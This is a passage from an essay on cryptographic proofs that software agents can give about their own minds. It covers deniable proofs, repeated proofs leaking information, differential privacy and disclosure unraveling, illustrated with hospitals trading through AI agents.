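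Claire doesn't need the officer, because she can hash Alice's first message and use the result as her challenge. Alice can't tell it from a random number, but a recording of the exchange will convince anyone. In the earlier example, the first message was 16, the challenge was 3 and the answer was 3. Suppose the hash of 16 is 3, which any outsider can confirm. A forger who lacks the secret has to pick the challenge and the answer first, and then solve for the first message. Lyon's agent made the transcript (4, 2, 5) that way, and it fails unless the hash of 4 happens to be 2. With only eleven possible challenges, a forger would soon find a match by chance, but real systems have far too many challenges for that to work.

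In the Fiat–Shamir method, from *How To Prove Yourself* (Fiat and Shamir, 1987), the prover calculates this hash herself. If she hashes the text of a pledge along with her first message, the proof also serves as her signature on the pledge, as *From Identification to Signatures* explains.

According to *zkComposer* (2026), proofs about AI models normally use this method because a live exchange is impractical in most deployments. Liang and colleagues present transferability as an advantage of their system, since anyone can check one of its proofs in under half a second. Confidential-DPproof, the system that took 100 hours, is interactive and leaves no proof to pass on, but its auditor must stay online throughout. If Alice used the standard tools, she would give Claire permanent proof of her loyalty that Claire could show to others.

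Turin wants such a certificate, but the hospitals that rely on it need to know what went into the hash. Suppose the hash covers the first message, 16, but not the public value. A cheat who gets the challenge 3 could pick the answer 5, then look for a public value *y* that makes 2<sup>5</sup> equal 16 · *y*<sup>3</sup>. The value 16 works, so the cheat has a valid proof about a value chosen to fit it. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a system for proving the scores that one model gives another's answers. The system prevents this by also hashing the request, the verifier's identity and the commitment to the weights. Including Claire's identity wouldn't make Alice's proof private, because anyone could still check it and would also learn whom it was for.

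Proofs that work backward through a network's layers have a further problem. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that for any hash function, someone can build a circuit for which the hashed version of such a proof verifies a false statement. The circuit depends on the hash function, so the market's hospitals should be wary of any circuit Turin designed itself.

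### "The claim is true, or I know your key"

Jakobsson and colleagues found a way to make a proof that convinces only one person. Suppose Claire has a secret key and a matching public key. Instead of proving the claim Θ, Alice proves

Θ **or** "I know Claire's secret key."

Claire knows that she hasn't given her key to anyone, so the second half must be false of Alice, and Θ must be true. The police can't reason this way, because Claire knows her own key and could have made the same proof herself even if Θ were false. Handing them her key doesn't help, because it only confirms that she could have forged the proof.

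Here is a small version of their method, again modulo 23. Alice claims to know the secret number 7 behind the public value 13. This claim stands in for one about her mind. Claire's secret key is 8 and her public key is 3, because 2<sup>8</sup> is 3.

1. Alice makes a Pedersen commitment to 5 with the blinding number 4, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> · 3<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. She picks a random number, 2, and calculates her first message, 2<sup>2</sup> = 4.
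3. She hashes 16 and 4 together. Suppose the result is 9.
4. The challenge is the hash plus the committed number, 9 + 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11.
5. Her answer is 2 + 3 · 7 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11.

Alice sends all of this to Claire, who checks the commitment and the hash, then checks that 2<sup>1</sup> equals 4 · 13<sup>3</sup>. Both are 2. Alice couldn't control the challenge, because she had to fix the 5 before she saw the hash.

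Claire can choose the challenge and answer first. She picks 1 for the challenge and 9 for the answer, then solves for a first message of 4, since 2<sup>9</sup> and 4 · 13 are both 6 modulo 23. If she also uses 16 as her commitment, the hash is again 9, so the committed number must be 1 − 9, or 3 modulo 11. Her secret key lets her work out that the blinding number 7 opens 16 as 3, because 2<sup>3</sup> · 3<sup>7</sup> is 16 modulo 23. The proof passes every check, and Claire made it without knowing Alice's secret.

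For a claim about a whole mind, Alice could build the "or" into the circuit, which would accept either a state with the right property or Claire's secret key. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, it would hide which one she supplied. Checking a key takes very little computation compared with running a language model, so deniability would add almost nothing to the proving time.

The method fails if Claire can show that she couldn't have forged the proof. For example, she might have generated her key jointly with the police, so that each holds half of it. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest requiring her, when she registers the key, to prove that she knows all of it while she can communicate only with the registrar. The police would also believe the proof if they thought Claire too honest to forge one. Encrypting the proof for Claire helps, because others can't tell an encrypted proof from random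 data, and an honest Claire wouldn't decrypt it for them.

### Messages that either side could have written

Billions of people already use a simpler kind of deniability through WhatsApp and Signal. Both apps use successors to Off-the-Record, a protocol for private chats that Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer proposed in 2004. Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues explain how it works in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* Two people share a secret key and use it to attach a tag to each message. If Alice receives a message with a valid tag and she didn't write it, she knows the other person did, but an outsider can't tell which of them wrote it. Off-the-Record also publishes old keys, so that anyone could have forged an old conversation.

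Email, by contrast, usually carries proof that can be passed on, because mail servers such as Google's sign outgoing messages to combat spam. In 2016 somebody leaked about 58,000 emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the campaign suggested that they had been doctored. Security researchers used the servers' signatures to show that the emails were unaltered, even though the writers had never chosen to sign anything.

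The current standard for deniability is strict. *HDKEM* (2026) assumes that an accuser may hand a judge everything she has, including the random numbers she used, and that the accused person's own keys may also leak.

### Receipts for votes and for beliefs

Alice wants to be able to deny her proof, but a voter needs protection even when she would be happy to prove how she voted. If she had a receipt, she could sell her vote, and her employer could demand to see the receipt. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra addressed this problem in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994). A voting scheme is receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to.

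Voters still want to know that their votes counted. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that the voting center give each voter a proof designated for that voter alone. The proof convinces her but not someone who threatens her to learn how she voted, because she could forge a proof for whichever candidate he prefers.

A mind that can prove its allegiance can be bribed or coerced, like a voter with a receipt showing how she voted. A company could offer promotions to employees who prove that they support its favorite candidate, and a party could expel officials who can't prove their loyalty. People can take a loyalty oath without meaning it, which makes oaths less useful to whoever demands them but protects those who disagree. Even a deniable proof would remove this protection, because designating a proof for one recipient only stops it from convincing people who get it secondhand, and the company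 would have the employee designate the proof for the company.

To be safe from such demands, a mind would have to be unable to prove its beliefs convincingly to anyone. That would be the case if it could commit to a second, obedient version of itself and prove things about that version instead. But then Lyon couldn't trust its promises either, since Lyon needs to know that the committed mind is the one that acts. Turin could again solve this with a small agent that has a short memory, by tying only its loading-dock agent to a public commitment. Lyon would then have reason to believe proofs about the dock, but nobody would have reason to believe proofs about the rest of Turin's mind.

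### Recipients who can't lie

Deniability depends on the recipient being able to lie. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019), in *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, point out that secure hardware can remove this ability. If a trusted chip in Claire's device attests that a message came from Alice, anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer will be convinced, and Alice can't detect the attestation. Gunn and colleagues demonstrated this with Signal and note that the same approach lets the verifier in an interactive zero-knowledge proof convince others.

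They also describe a defense in which Claire's device attests, before Alice says anything, that it won't vouch for the conversation, or that its keys also exist outside the protected hardware, where Claire could use them to forge messages. This works against someone who can only change the device's software. They show that if someone can install new hardware in the device, Alice has no defense unless she gives up proving to Claire that the messages are hers.

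The problem is worse when the recipient of a proof can also prove things about herself. If Claire is also software, and has committed to each step of her history, she could prove that she received Alice's proof and never used her key to forge one. The same commitments that make her promises believable would also make others believe her if she informed on Alice, so Alice would be safer confiding in someone who can't prove much about herself.

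### Whether people accept a denial

Even without such hardware, a denial has to persuade somebody. Two American studies published in 2023 tested whether it would. In two surveys, Reitinger and colleagues asked 1,200 people to imagine being jurors in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe. The evidence was a screenshot of a text message, and each participant saw one of several defenses.

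| Defense in the first survey (100 people each) | Result |
|---|---|
| The governor says the message is fake | 66% believed that he definitely or probably took the bribe |
| Participants can try a tool for faking such messages | 13% believed it |
| Any of the four other defenses, such as expert testimony | At most 29% believed it |

About 70 percent of participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could, yet most of those who heard a bare denial still believed the screenshot. Comparing the other defenses with a bare denial may exaggerate their effect, since a defendant who offers no evidence looks suspicious. In the second survey, which had 200 people for each defense, the forgery tool worked significantly better than cryptographers explaining in plain language that nothing proved who wrote the message. Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2023) likewise recommend that messaging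 apps let people edit the messages stored on their own phones. This suggests that any designated-verifier software for Alice should include a button that forges proofs.

In *Cryptographic Deniability*, Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023) surveyed 664 people about everyday situations. Participants imagined being told that someone had spoken badly of them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much they would trust the claim.

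| Who makes the claim | Spoken claim | Shows the chat in the app |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person | 7.94 | 9.33 |
| An acquaintance | 5.93 | 8.31 |
| A distrusted person | 3.60 | 6.65 |

Showing the chat made everyone more believable, even though a chat in a deniable app proves nothing to a third party. But people were more likely to believe someone they trusted who showed no chat than someone they distrusted who did.

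Yadav and colleagues also examined 228 American court cases that mentioned WhatsApp chats, and concluded that deniability is ineffective for the people who may need it. The chats served as evidence in 155 of the cases, and no judge rejected a chat because someone could have forged it. Leiken and Park, in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, reply that courts have always admitted evidence that someone could have forged, such as letters and testimony, and then asked who produced it and whether anything supports it. They think deniability is still valuable, mostly outside court. Ideally, a deniable chat would be like a conversation on a walk in the woods, which others can learn about only from someone's word.

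Claire's word could still be enough to ruin Alice. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten at a meeting belongs to the movement, and that Claire names nine out of ten members to the police but also one in ten non-members. Among 100 people, she names 9 members and 9 others, so the police should think a person she names is 50 percent likely to be a member. If she names only one non-member in a hundred, that rises to 91 percent. A transferable proof would make Alice's membership nearly certain, regardless of who handed it over. Deniability therefore protects Alice well against thieves and known liars, but poorly against an informer with a good reputation.

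### Choosing who can check

Deniable promises are hard to enforce. If Turin keeps its stock, Lyon can't use a deniable proof to show a court or other hospitals that Turin promised to ship, because Lyon could have made the proof itself. Turin's standing pledge to the market depends on Turin's reputation, so the pledge needs a transferable proof. A deniable proof is enough for Claire, who only wants to know whether she can talk safely. It could also be enough for a single swap if it covers the decision to ship, since Lyon would not sue over a few pallets anyway.

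Most people seem to prefer having evidence. In the survey by Yadav and colleagues, 60.2 percent wanted only messages whose authorship the sender can't deny, and 12.7 percent wanted only deniable ones. *Deniable Encrypted Messaging* (Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) recommends letting users choose openly for each conversation.

Turin could also choose an option in between and designate a proof for an association of hospitals. In a version by Jakobsson and colleagues, each member holds a share of the key and forging a proof requires every member's share, so any member who has kept its share safe can rely on the proof. But an outsider who is sure that at least one member would refuse to take part in a forgery will also believe the proof, and outsiders are more likely to be sure of this as the association grows. Giving each member a separate proof avoids this problem but requires more proofs.

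A proof can also expire. Reitinger and colleagues describe a proposal for email in which providers publish their old signing keys, so that a message leaked later could have been forged. Turin could similarly prove that "the pledge is true, or I know the key that a timekeeping service will publish on Friday." Anyone who trusts the service to keep its key secret can rely on the proof until Friday, when the key becomes public and anybody could make such a proof.

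Expiry would suit a promise that matters for one night, and it protects Turin from someone who steals Lyon's files a year later. It doesn't stop Lyon from taking the proof to a notary on Thursday and getting a dated record that the proof existed before the key became public.

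## How many small proofs add up

Even if Lyon can't pass on a proof from Turin, Lyon still learns that the claim is true, and it remembers what Turin proved last month. Each proof may perfectly hide everything else about Turin's agent, but the claims together can describe the agent in detail.

This isn't a flaw in the cryptography. A simulator that can imitate one proof without the secret can imitate a whole series by running again each time. Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that repeating a proof in this way preserves zero knowledge. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of the Conjugacy for Permutation Groups* (2008) restates their result for perfect zero-knowledge proofs run one after another. Turin could therefore prove the same claim to Lyon a thousand times, and Lyon would learn no more than it did the first time.

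But the simulator is given the claim and only has to work when the claim is true. Zero knowledge therefore protects only the witness, and each new claim reveals new information however good the proof is.

### Counting bits

Suppose Lyon knows only that Turin's agent is one of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) equally likely types of mind. A well-chosen claim is true of half the remaining types, so proving it rules out the other half. Ten such proofs leave 1,024 types, and twenty leave one.

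If a claim is true of a fraction *f* of the remaining types, proving it gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits of information. A claim true of half the types gives one bit. A claim true of 99 percent gives 0.014 bits and leaves 1,038,090 candidates, while its opposite, true of 1 percent, gives 6.6 bits. If Lyon asks which of the two is true, the answer gives 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, Lyon would need about 250 unrelated questions to identify the agent.

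Measured in bits, proving that a promise is honest reveals very little. If one agent in five is a cheat, proving that Turin's agent is not gives Lyon 0.32 bits of information, which Turin wants Lyon to have. Most of the exposure comes from other facts a trading partner may want to know, such as whether Turin is solvent or how much stock it holds.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, did this accounting for banks that prove to supervisors that their lending models meet set limits. Ten pass-or-fail checks every quarter reveal at most 40 bits a year, which they consider far too few to reconstruct a model. That is too few to copy the weights, but 40 bits can single out one possibility among a trillion, so they could be enough for someone who already has a list of candidates and wants to know which one is real.

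Numbers are especially easy to extract. Suppose Turin's reserve price, the lowest it will accept for a drug, is a whole number of euros from 0 to 127. Turin proves that the price is below 64, then that it is at least 32, below 48, at least 40, below 44, below 42 and at least 41. Together these proofs reveal that the price is 41, though any one of them alone would leave dozens of possible prices. *McFIL* (2023), which describes a tool for finding the most revealing questions, explains that 32 comparisons can recover any 32-bit number in the same way, even if each comparison is perfectly secure. The tool found an approximate version of this binary search by itself.

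Faster proofs make such a search easier. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a gateway built for AI agents to exchange proofs instead of data. In one example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. A proof about a 32-bit number takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. If the agent receiving the proofs could choose the limits freely, it could find the exact amount in about a quarter of a second.

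### Harmless questions in combination

Statisticians met this problem decades ago, when they began to let outsiders query databases about people. Refusing questions about individuals isn't enough to protect their privacy. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) gives the example of someone who asks for the total of all employees' salaries, then for the total without Jay Doe's, and subtracts to find Jay Doe's salary.

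A database can refuse questions about groups that are very small or that include nearly everyone. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how to get around such limits with what they called a tracker. Suppose Turin's agent will prove counts about its 1,000 patients, but only for groups of between 10 and 990. Lyon wants to know whether the mayor, who is one of the patients, has diabetes. It asks how many patients are either women or a mayor with diabetes, and Turin proves that the answer is 481. It then asks how many are either men or a mayor with diabetes, and Turin proves that the answer is 520. If no patient were in both groups, the counts would add up to 1,000. They add up to 1,001, so the mayor is in both groups and has diabetes.

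Approximate answers don't necessarily keep the facts private either. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database of *n* yes-or-no entries, which here could be *n* facts about a mind. An attacker may ask how many facts in any group are true, and each answer is off by at most *E*. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) summarizes their proof that an attacker who asks about every possible group, then finds any set of facts that fits all the answers, will get at most 4*E* of them wrong.

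Some false facts may be marked true in the attacker's version. The correct count of true facts in that group is 0, so the answer was at most *E*. The attacker's version matches the answer to within *E*, so it contains at most 2*E* of these errors. By the same reasoning, it marks at most 2*E* true facts as false. With 10,000 facts and answers that are off by up to 50, the attacker makes at most 200 errors and gets at least 98 percent of the facts right.

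There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> groups, too many to ask about them all. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that about *n* log<sup>2</sup> *n* questions about random groups are enough to recover nearly everything if the errors are well below √*n*, which is 100 in this example. Software can ask that many questions, a million or so. With fewer answers, many different databases may fit, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out, and the attacker can't tell which is correct.

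The attack can be fast enough in practice, even though the survey *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) gives its running time as growing with *n*<sup>5</sup> log<sup>4</sup> *n*. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports a successful attack of this type on Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to its answers. Diffix keeps its noise "sticky" so that repeating a question doesn't average the noise away. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes attacks that use the sticky noise to test whether a secret value is above or below some number, and then find the value by bisection, much as Lyon found Turin's reserve price.

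People may also ask how close a mind's values are to someone else's. A few exact distances locate a point on a map, and *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) studies how quickly approximate distances can do the same in more general spaces.

### Noise and certainty

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much noise is enough. Take two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ in a single entry, and a procedure *M* that gives randomized answers. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

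Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

When *δ* is zero, an answer can change an observer's odds on one version over the other by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. When *ε* is small, the answer reveals little about any single entry.

The definition is useful here because the losses add up in a known way. After *k* answers, each with the same *ε* and *δ*, the total is at most *kε* and *kδ*. In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter limit for many small losses. If one accepts an extra failure probability *δ*′, the total is at most

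*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*′)) + *kε*(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1).

For 1,000 answers with *ε* = 0.01, simple addition gives a total *ε* of 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000. With *δ*′ at one in a million, the tighter formula gives 1.76, or a factor of about 6. Uddin and colleagues suggest a noise budget of this kind if banks start to publish actual values instead of pass-or-fail results.

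An exact proof doesn't fit into such a budget. An agent that lacks the property has almost no chance of producing a valid proof, so the factor has no useful limit. Turin could make its answer private by adding noise. With probability *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>), a program could report truthfully whether Turin's agent will ship, and otherwise report the opposite. With *ε* = 0.1, the report is true 52.5 percent of the time. If Lyon already thinks that four in five agents are honest, a "yes" raises its confidence from 80 to just under 82 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would take an *ε* of at least 3.2. Differential privacy makes a promise less useful because it limits how much the promise can change the other side's odds.

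However, Turin can add noise to other facts and keep the promise exact. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how to do this with a price in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, an earlier version of their paper on hidden auction rules. Instead of charging $17, a seller charges $1,000 with probability 17/1,000 and otherwise nothing. The seller commits to a random number, the buyer then supplies another, and the two numbers are combined to decide the draw. The seller proves in zero knowledge that the result follows from the hidden price and the combined number. The buyer can be sure the draw was fair but doesn't learn the price.

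Few buyers would enjoy that gamble. Canetti and colleagues also consider milder noise, in which the payment differs from the price by *z* with probability

((1 − *α*)/(1 + *α*)) · *α*<sup>|*z*|</sup>.

If *α* is 0.9, any given payment is equally likely, to within 10 percent, whether the price is 17 or 18. But the noise then has a standard deviation of about 13, which is large for a price of 17. Turin could blur its stock levels or costs this way, because a rough figure is often good enough for planning, but there is no rough figure for whether a truck leaves.

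### An outcome that reveals the rules

Sometimes one result is enough to expose a secret. Suppose an association of hospitals chooses which joint project to fund. It gives each hospital *i* a secret weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the project with the highest weighted total value, *W*. To make honest bidding worthwhile, it pays each hospital the project's total weighted value to the other hospitals, divided by that hospital's own weight. The hospital's value from the project plus its payment then equals *W*/*w*<sub>i</sub>, so the hospital does best when the association makes *W* as large as possible.

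| Hospital | Secret weight | Value of the chosen project | Payment | Value plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 1/3 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| C | 1/6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The association could commit to its weights and prove in zero knowledge that it followed them. But if the bids and payments are public, anyone can fill in the last column. The weights are proportional to 1/12, 1/18 and 1/36, or 3 to 2 to 1. Since they add up to 1, they must be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Canetti and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders and any weights, unless nobody values any of the options. If an agent weighs other parties' interests by secret weights and compensates them by a rule like this, a single decision could reveal whom it favors.

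The bidders could compute the result jointly, which would hide their bids and let each learn only its own payment. Hospital A would then know that *W*/*w*<sub>A</sub> is 12, which doesn't reveal its weight. If A and B shared their results, they would learn that their weights are in a ratio of 3 to 2. Canetti and colleagues suggest making the proofs deniable, so that no bidder can convince another of what it received. Only bidders who trust each other could then pool their results. Joint computation also takes much more work, and a large enough group of participants could corrupt it.

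### Pooling proofs from different partners

Turin might prove ten things to Lyon and ten others to a hospital in Marseille. Each set of proofs would narrow a million types down to about a thousand. If the two hospitals know they dealt with the same agent, they can combine the two sets and identify its type.

Many systems for AI agents make it easy to combine what an agent's separate proofs reveal. Gopalakrishna's gateway ties every proof to the identities of both agents and records it in a permanent log, which prevents an agent from reusing an old proof or disowning one it gave. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposed standards for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. One gives every agent a public identity and keeps registries of its reputation and the checks it has passed. Another adds privacy through zero-knowledge proofs, but also a risk score from 0 to 100, which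 can reveal more than six bits of information. Only 2 of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI agents had been finalized.

Even with Turin's name removed, anyone can link its proofs if they all refer to the same published commitment. Pedersen's method lets Turin disguise the commitment. In the earlier example, Turin committed to 5 by publishing 16. Multiplying 16 by 3<sup>2</sup> gives 6 modulo 23, which is also a commitment to 5 but looks unrelated to 16. Turin then has to show that a certifier approved the value in the new commitment, without revealing which of the old commitments it came from.

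With anonymous credentials, which David Chaum proposed in 1985, an issuer signs a set of facts about someone. To reveal one of those facts, the holder proves in zero knowledge that she has a valid signature covering it, without showing the signature. Each proof uses fresh random numbers, so nobody can link two proofs, even with the issuer's help.

Digital identity wallets are slowly moving in this direction. European Union law requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, and calls for techniques that prevent linking when a service doesn't need to know who someone is. In the two main credential formats, the issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each fact, and the holder reveals only the facts she chooses. A bar can check that she is over 18 without seeing her address. But the hashes and the signature are the same every time, so two bars can tell they served the same customer.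 The usual remedy is for the issuer to provide a batch of single-use credentials. This stops the bars from linking her visits on their own, but an issuer that keeps records and works with them can still trace her.

Anonymous credentials would be better, but most schemes need signatures that the secure chips in phones don't support. Google's researchers found a way to prove in zero knowledge that someone holds an ordinary signed credential, and in 2025 the company added the method to Google Wallet for age checks and published the code.

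Unlinkability has limits when the claims themselves are distinctive. If a certifier has issued credentials to 1,000 agents, ten bits are enough to tell them apart, so an agent that proves ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts in one conversation has effectively identified itself. Unlinkability also conflicts with reputation, because a cheat that nobody can recognize can start afresh with every partner. A credential can therefore generate a separate lasting pseudonym for each partner. Lyon would recognize the agent from earlier dealings, while Marseille would see a different pseudonym. In the hospitals' case, the address on the truck would probably identify Turin anyway.

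### Copies

A survey of 1,000 copies of one digital mind can produce a detailed profile of that mind even if each copy answers only one question, because whatever one copy proves about their shared weights or memories is true of all the others. The same survey of 1,000 people would reveal almost nothing about any of them. If twenty copies each proved one fact to a different partner, each might believe it had revealed a single bit, but the twenty proofs together could identify the mind they came from.

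Copies diverge as they have new experiences, so a proof of what one copy plans to do tonight may not apply to the others. Character and old memories, which people may care about most, are more likely to stay the same across copies. A copy gains little by refusing to answer if another copy has already answered, and a mind that someone copied without its permission can't stop its copies' disclosures. Separate pseudonyms help only if observers can't work out which ones belong to copies of the same mind.

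### Keeping the total down

The most direct remedy is a lifetime budget for disclosure. If Turin wants to remain one of at least 1,024 types out of about a million, it can reveal ten bits in total. Each proof reveals log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits, and Turin has to add up the bits it reveals to everyone, since its partners may pool their proofs. Copies must share one budget and keep a common record of what they have revealed.

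But *f* depends on what the other side already knows. A claim that seems safe because 99 percent of agents satisfy it could settle the question for someone who has narrowed the list to two candidates. Bits also don't measure importance. Alice's membership of the pro-democracy movement might amount to only a few bits, but she would rather reveal a hundred facts about her taste in music. Once Turin has used up its budget, it can't prove anything new, and its refusals may start to reveal information too.

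A fixed menu of claims limits how much repeated proofs can reveal. In Gopalakrishna's system, only a governance team can define predicates, and it signs each one. This is meant to stop a compromised agent from inventing a check that is easy to pass, but a fixed menu also blocks binary searches. If the only question about price is whether it is below 64, Lyon learns at most one bit, however often it asks. With *m* thresholds, the price can fall into *m* + 1 ranges, so the answers carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(*m* + 1) bits. The menu has to stay fixed, because if the team changes the threshold to 60 next year and 56 the year after, the search resumes at a slower pace.

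Menus work well for promises, because proving a standard promise reveals the same number of bits whether Turin proves it to one hospital or to ten thousand. They are a poor fit for unusual bargains, where the claim that would settle a partner's doubts may not be on the list.

Turin can also prove a conclusion instead of the reasons for it. Suppose a partner cares about ten conditions, and each is true of half of all agents, independently of the others. Proving all ten reveals ten bits, whether Turin gives ten proofs or a single proof that all of them hold. Proving the weaker claim that at least seven hold reveals only 2.5 bits, because 17 percent of agents meet that condition. Gopalakrishna's gateway can merge sixteen threshold proofs into one of 928 bytes, which saves space and checking time but reveals exactly what the separate proofs would.

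Finally, minds change, so old disclosures become less informative. If a yes-or-no trait has a 5 percent chance of flipping each month, one bit disclosed about it now gives only 0.06 bits about its state a year later. Turin's budget could therefore refill as fast as its agent changes. But Lyon needs the agent to stay disposed to keep its promises, and each time Turin proves this again, it may reveal something about the new version of the agent. That matters less for the small loading-dock agent, which has few secrets.

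## When silence is read as guilt

Suppose Turin's agent has used up its disclosure budget and turns down Lyon's next request for a proof. It may be protecting its privacy or hiding a plan to keep the stock, and Lyon can't tell which. But if most honest agents would have agreed to the request, Lyon has good reason to be suspicious. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how this suspicion can push nearly everyone into disclosing, a process economists call unraveling.

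### From the top down

Suppose 100 agents have trustworthiness scores from 1 to 100, one at each score. A deal with an agent is worth its score. Partners compete for deals, so they offer each agent whatever they expect a deal with it to be worth. An agent can prove its score for free or stay silent, but it can't prove a false score.

If all the agents stay silent, partners value each of them at the average score, 50.5. Agents with scores of 51 or more therefore gain by proving their scores. Once they do, the silent agents are those with scores from 1 to 50, whose average is 25.5, so agents with scores from 26 to 50 now gain by speaking too. As this repeats, the average of those still silent falls to 13, then to 7, 4, 2.5 and 1.5. In the end, only the agent with a score of 1 gains nothing by speaking, and partners are right to value silence at 1.

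Nobody has lied or made a threat. The average agent still gets 50.5, so the agents as a group have given up their privacy for nothing. (In real trade there would be some gain, because partners could avoid bad deals.)

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Proving a score is free and exposes nothing else.
- Nobody can fake a proof.
- Every agent has a proof to offer, and partners know it.
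- Agents can prove their exact scores.
- A slightly higher score brings a slightly better offer.
- Everyone agrees on which scores are better.
- Partners draw the right conclusion from silence.

### What stops it

Some agents will stay silent if disclosure itself leaves them worse off. Suppose scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and proving its score lowers an agent's payoff by 10, whether through fees or exposure. Let *t* be the score at which an agent is indifferent between disclosing, which gets it *t* − 10, and staying silent. If everyone below *t* is silent, partners value silent agents at their average score, *t*/2. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20, so agents below 20 stay silent and partners value them at 10. The strong country that kept inspectors away from its weak point faced a loss of this kind.

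Silence is also safer if some agents have no evidence to disclose. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some people have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose this is true of 100 agents out of 900, and that their average score is 50. If partners value silence at 25, the 600 other agents with scores above 25 disclose them, and the 200 with lower scores stay silent. The 300 silent agents then have an average score of 25, so the partners have valued them correctly. Being grouped together helps the 200 low scorers and hurts the 100 agents without evidence, which are valued at half their average score. As proofs become more widely available, silence protects low scorers less. If only one agent in a hundred lacks evidence, silence is valued at about 9.

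Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both cases as examples of one model, in which each agent has its own cost of disclosure and nobody else knows what it is. If *x* is the agent's score, *c* its cost and *P* the value that partners put on silence, the agent discloses when *x* − *c* is at least *P*. Partners value silence correctly when

*P* = E[*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*].

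If *c* is 10 for everyone, this gives the cutoff of 20. If *c* is zero for some agents and infinite for the rest, it gives Dye's model. The general version suits minds with secrets, because partners know that a refusal can have many causes. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when costs are low, more uncertainty about them leads to less disclosure. They also fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, which included more bad news than a single fixed cost can explain. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely.

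But costs don't always prevent unraveling. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that everyone may still disclose if very bad outcomes are common enough. Suppose one agent in a hundred would do 10,000 worth of damage. If all agents were silent, a deal with one would be worth about −50 on average, so no partner would deal with a silent agent. Every agent with a score above 10 would then pay to prove it, instead of only those above 20. People might treat artificial minds this way if they believed a few were catastrophically dangerous.

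A coarse predicate works differently because it limits what an agent can prove. Suppose an agent can prove only that its score is at least 50. Partners assign a value of 75 to agents that prove it and 25 to the rest. They can't tell a score of 99 from 50, or 49 from 2. Adding a second pass mark at 75 would restart the unraveling. Agents scoring at least 75 would prove the higher mark, and the value assigned to those that prove only the lower one would drop from 75 to 62.5.

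Agents may not need finer proofs even when they are available, because many decisions are yes or no. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study buyers who choose among a few options. In a simple case, a buyer purchases if she expects quality of at least 75 out of 100. If every seller with quality of 50 or more proves only that, the average is 75 and she buys. A seller with quality of 95 gains nothing by proving more. Lyon's decision is similar, since its truck either leaves or doesn't. But if the buyer takes "at least 50" to mean "barely 50", sellers above 75 have to prove more, and the others sell nothing.

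In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) offer a way to tell which readings of silence are plausible. They rule out an outcome if some group could announce a different plan that only its members are able and willing to join, and that would benefit all of them once listeners understood it. In one of their examples, a centrist politician running for reelection knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the country. A voter who knew which was better would choose that challenger, but a voter who doesn't know prefers the centrist as a safe option. The politician would lose office by revealing either answer, so the voter has no good reason to read his silence as evidence for one challenger over the other.

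Another of their examples is a simple case of selective disclosure. In terms of agents, each is either reliable or unreliable and belongs to either camp A or camp B. Proving reliability helps an agent, but revealing its camp hurts it, whichever camp that is. A reliable agent gets 1 if it proves only its reliability, about 0.71 if all agents stay silent about everything, and −1 if it also reveals its camp. Reliable agents from both camps can announce that they will prove their reliability and keep their camps private. Only they can do this and all of them gain, so this outcome survives. Full disclosure can also be an equilibrium, but only if partners treat silence about the camp as a sign of one particular camp, even though members of both camps have the same reason to keep quiet. The privacy would disappear if partners began to favor camp A. Its members would then prove their membership,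 and partners would infer that agents who stayed silent about their camp belonged to camp B.

### How people read silence

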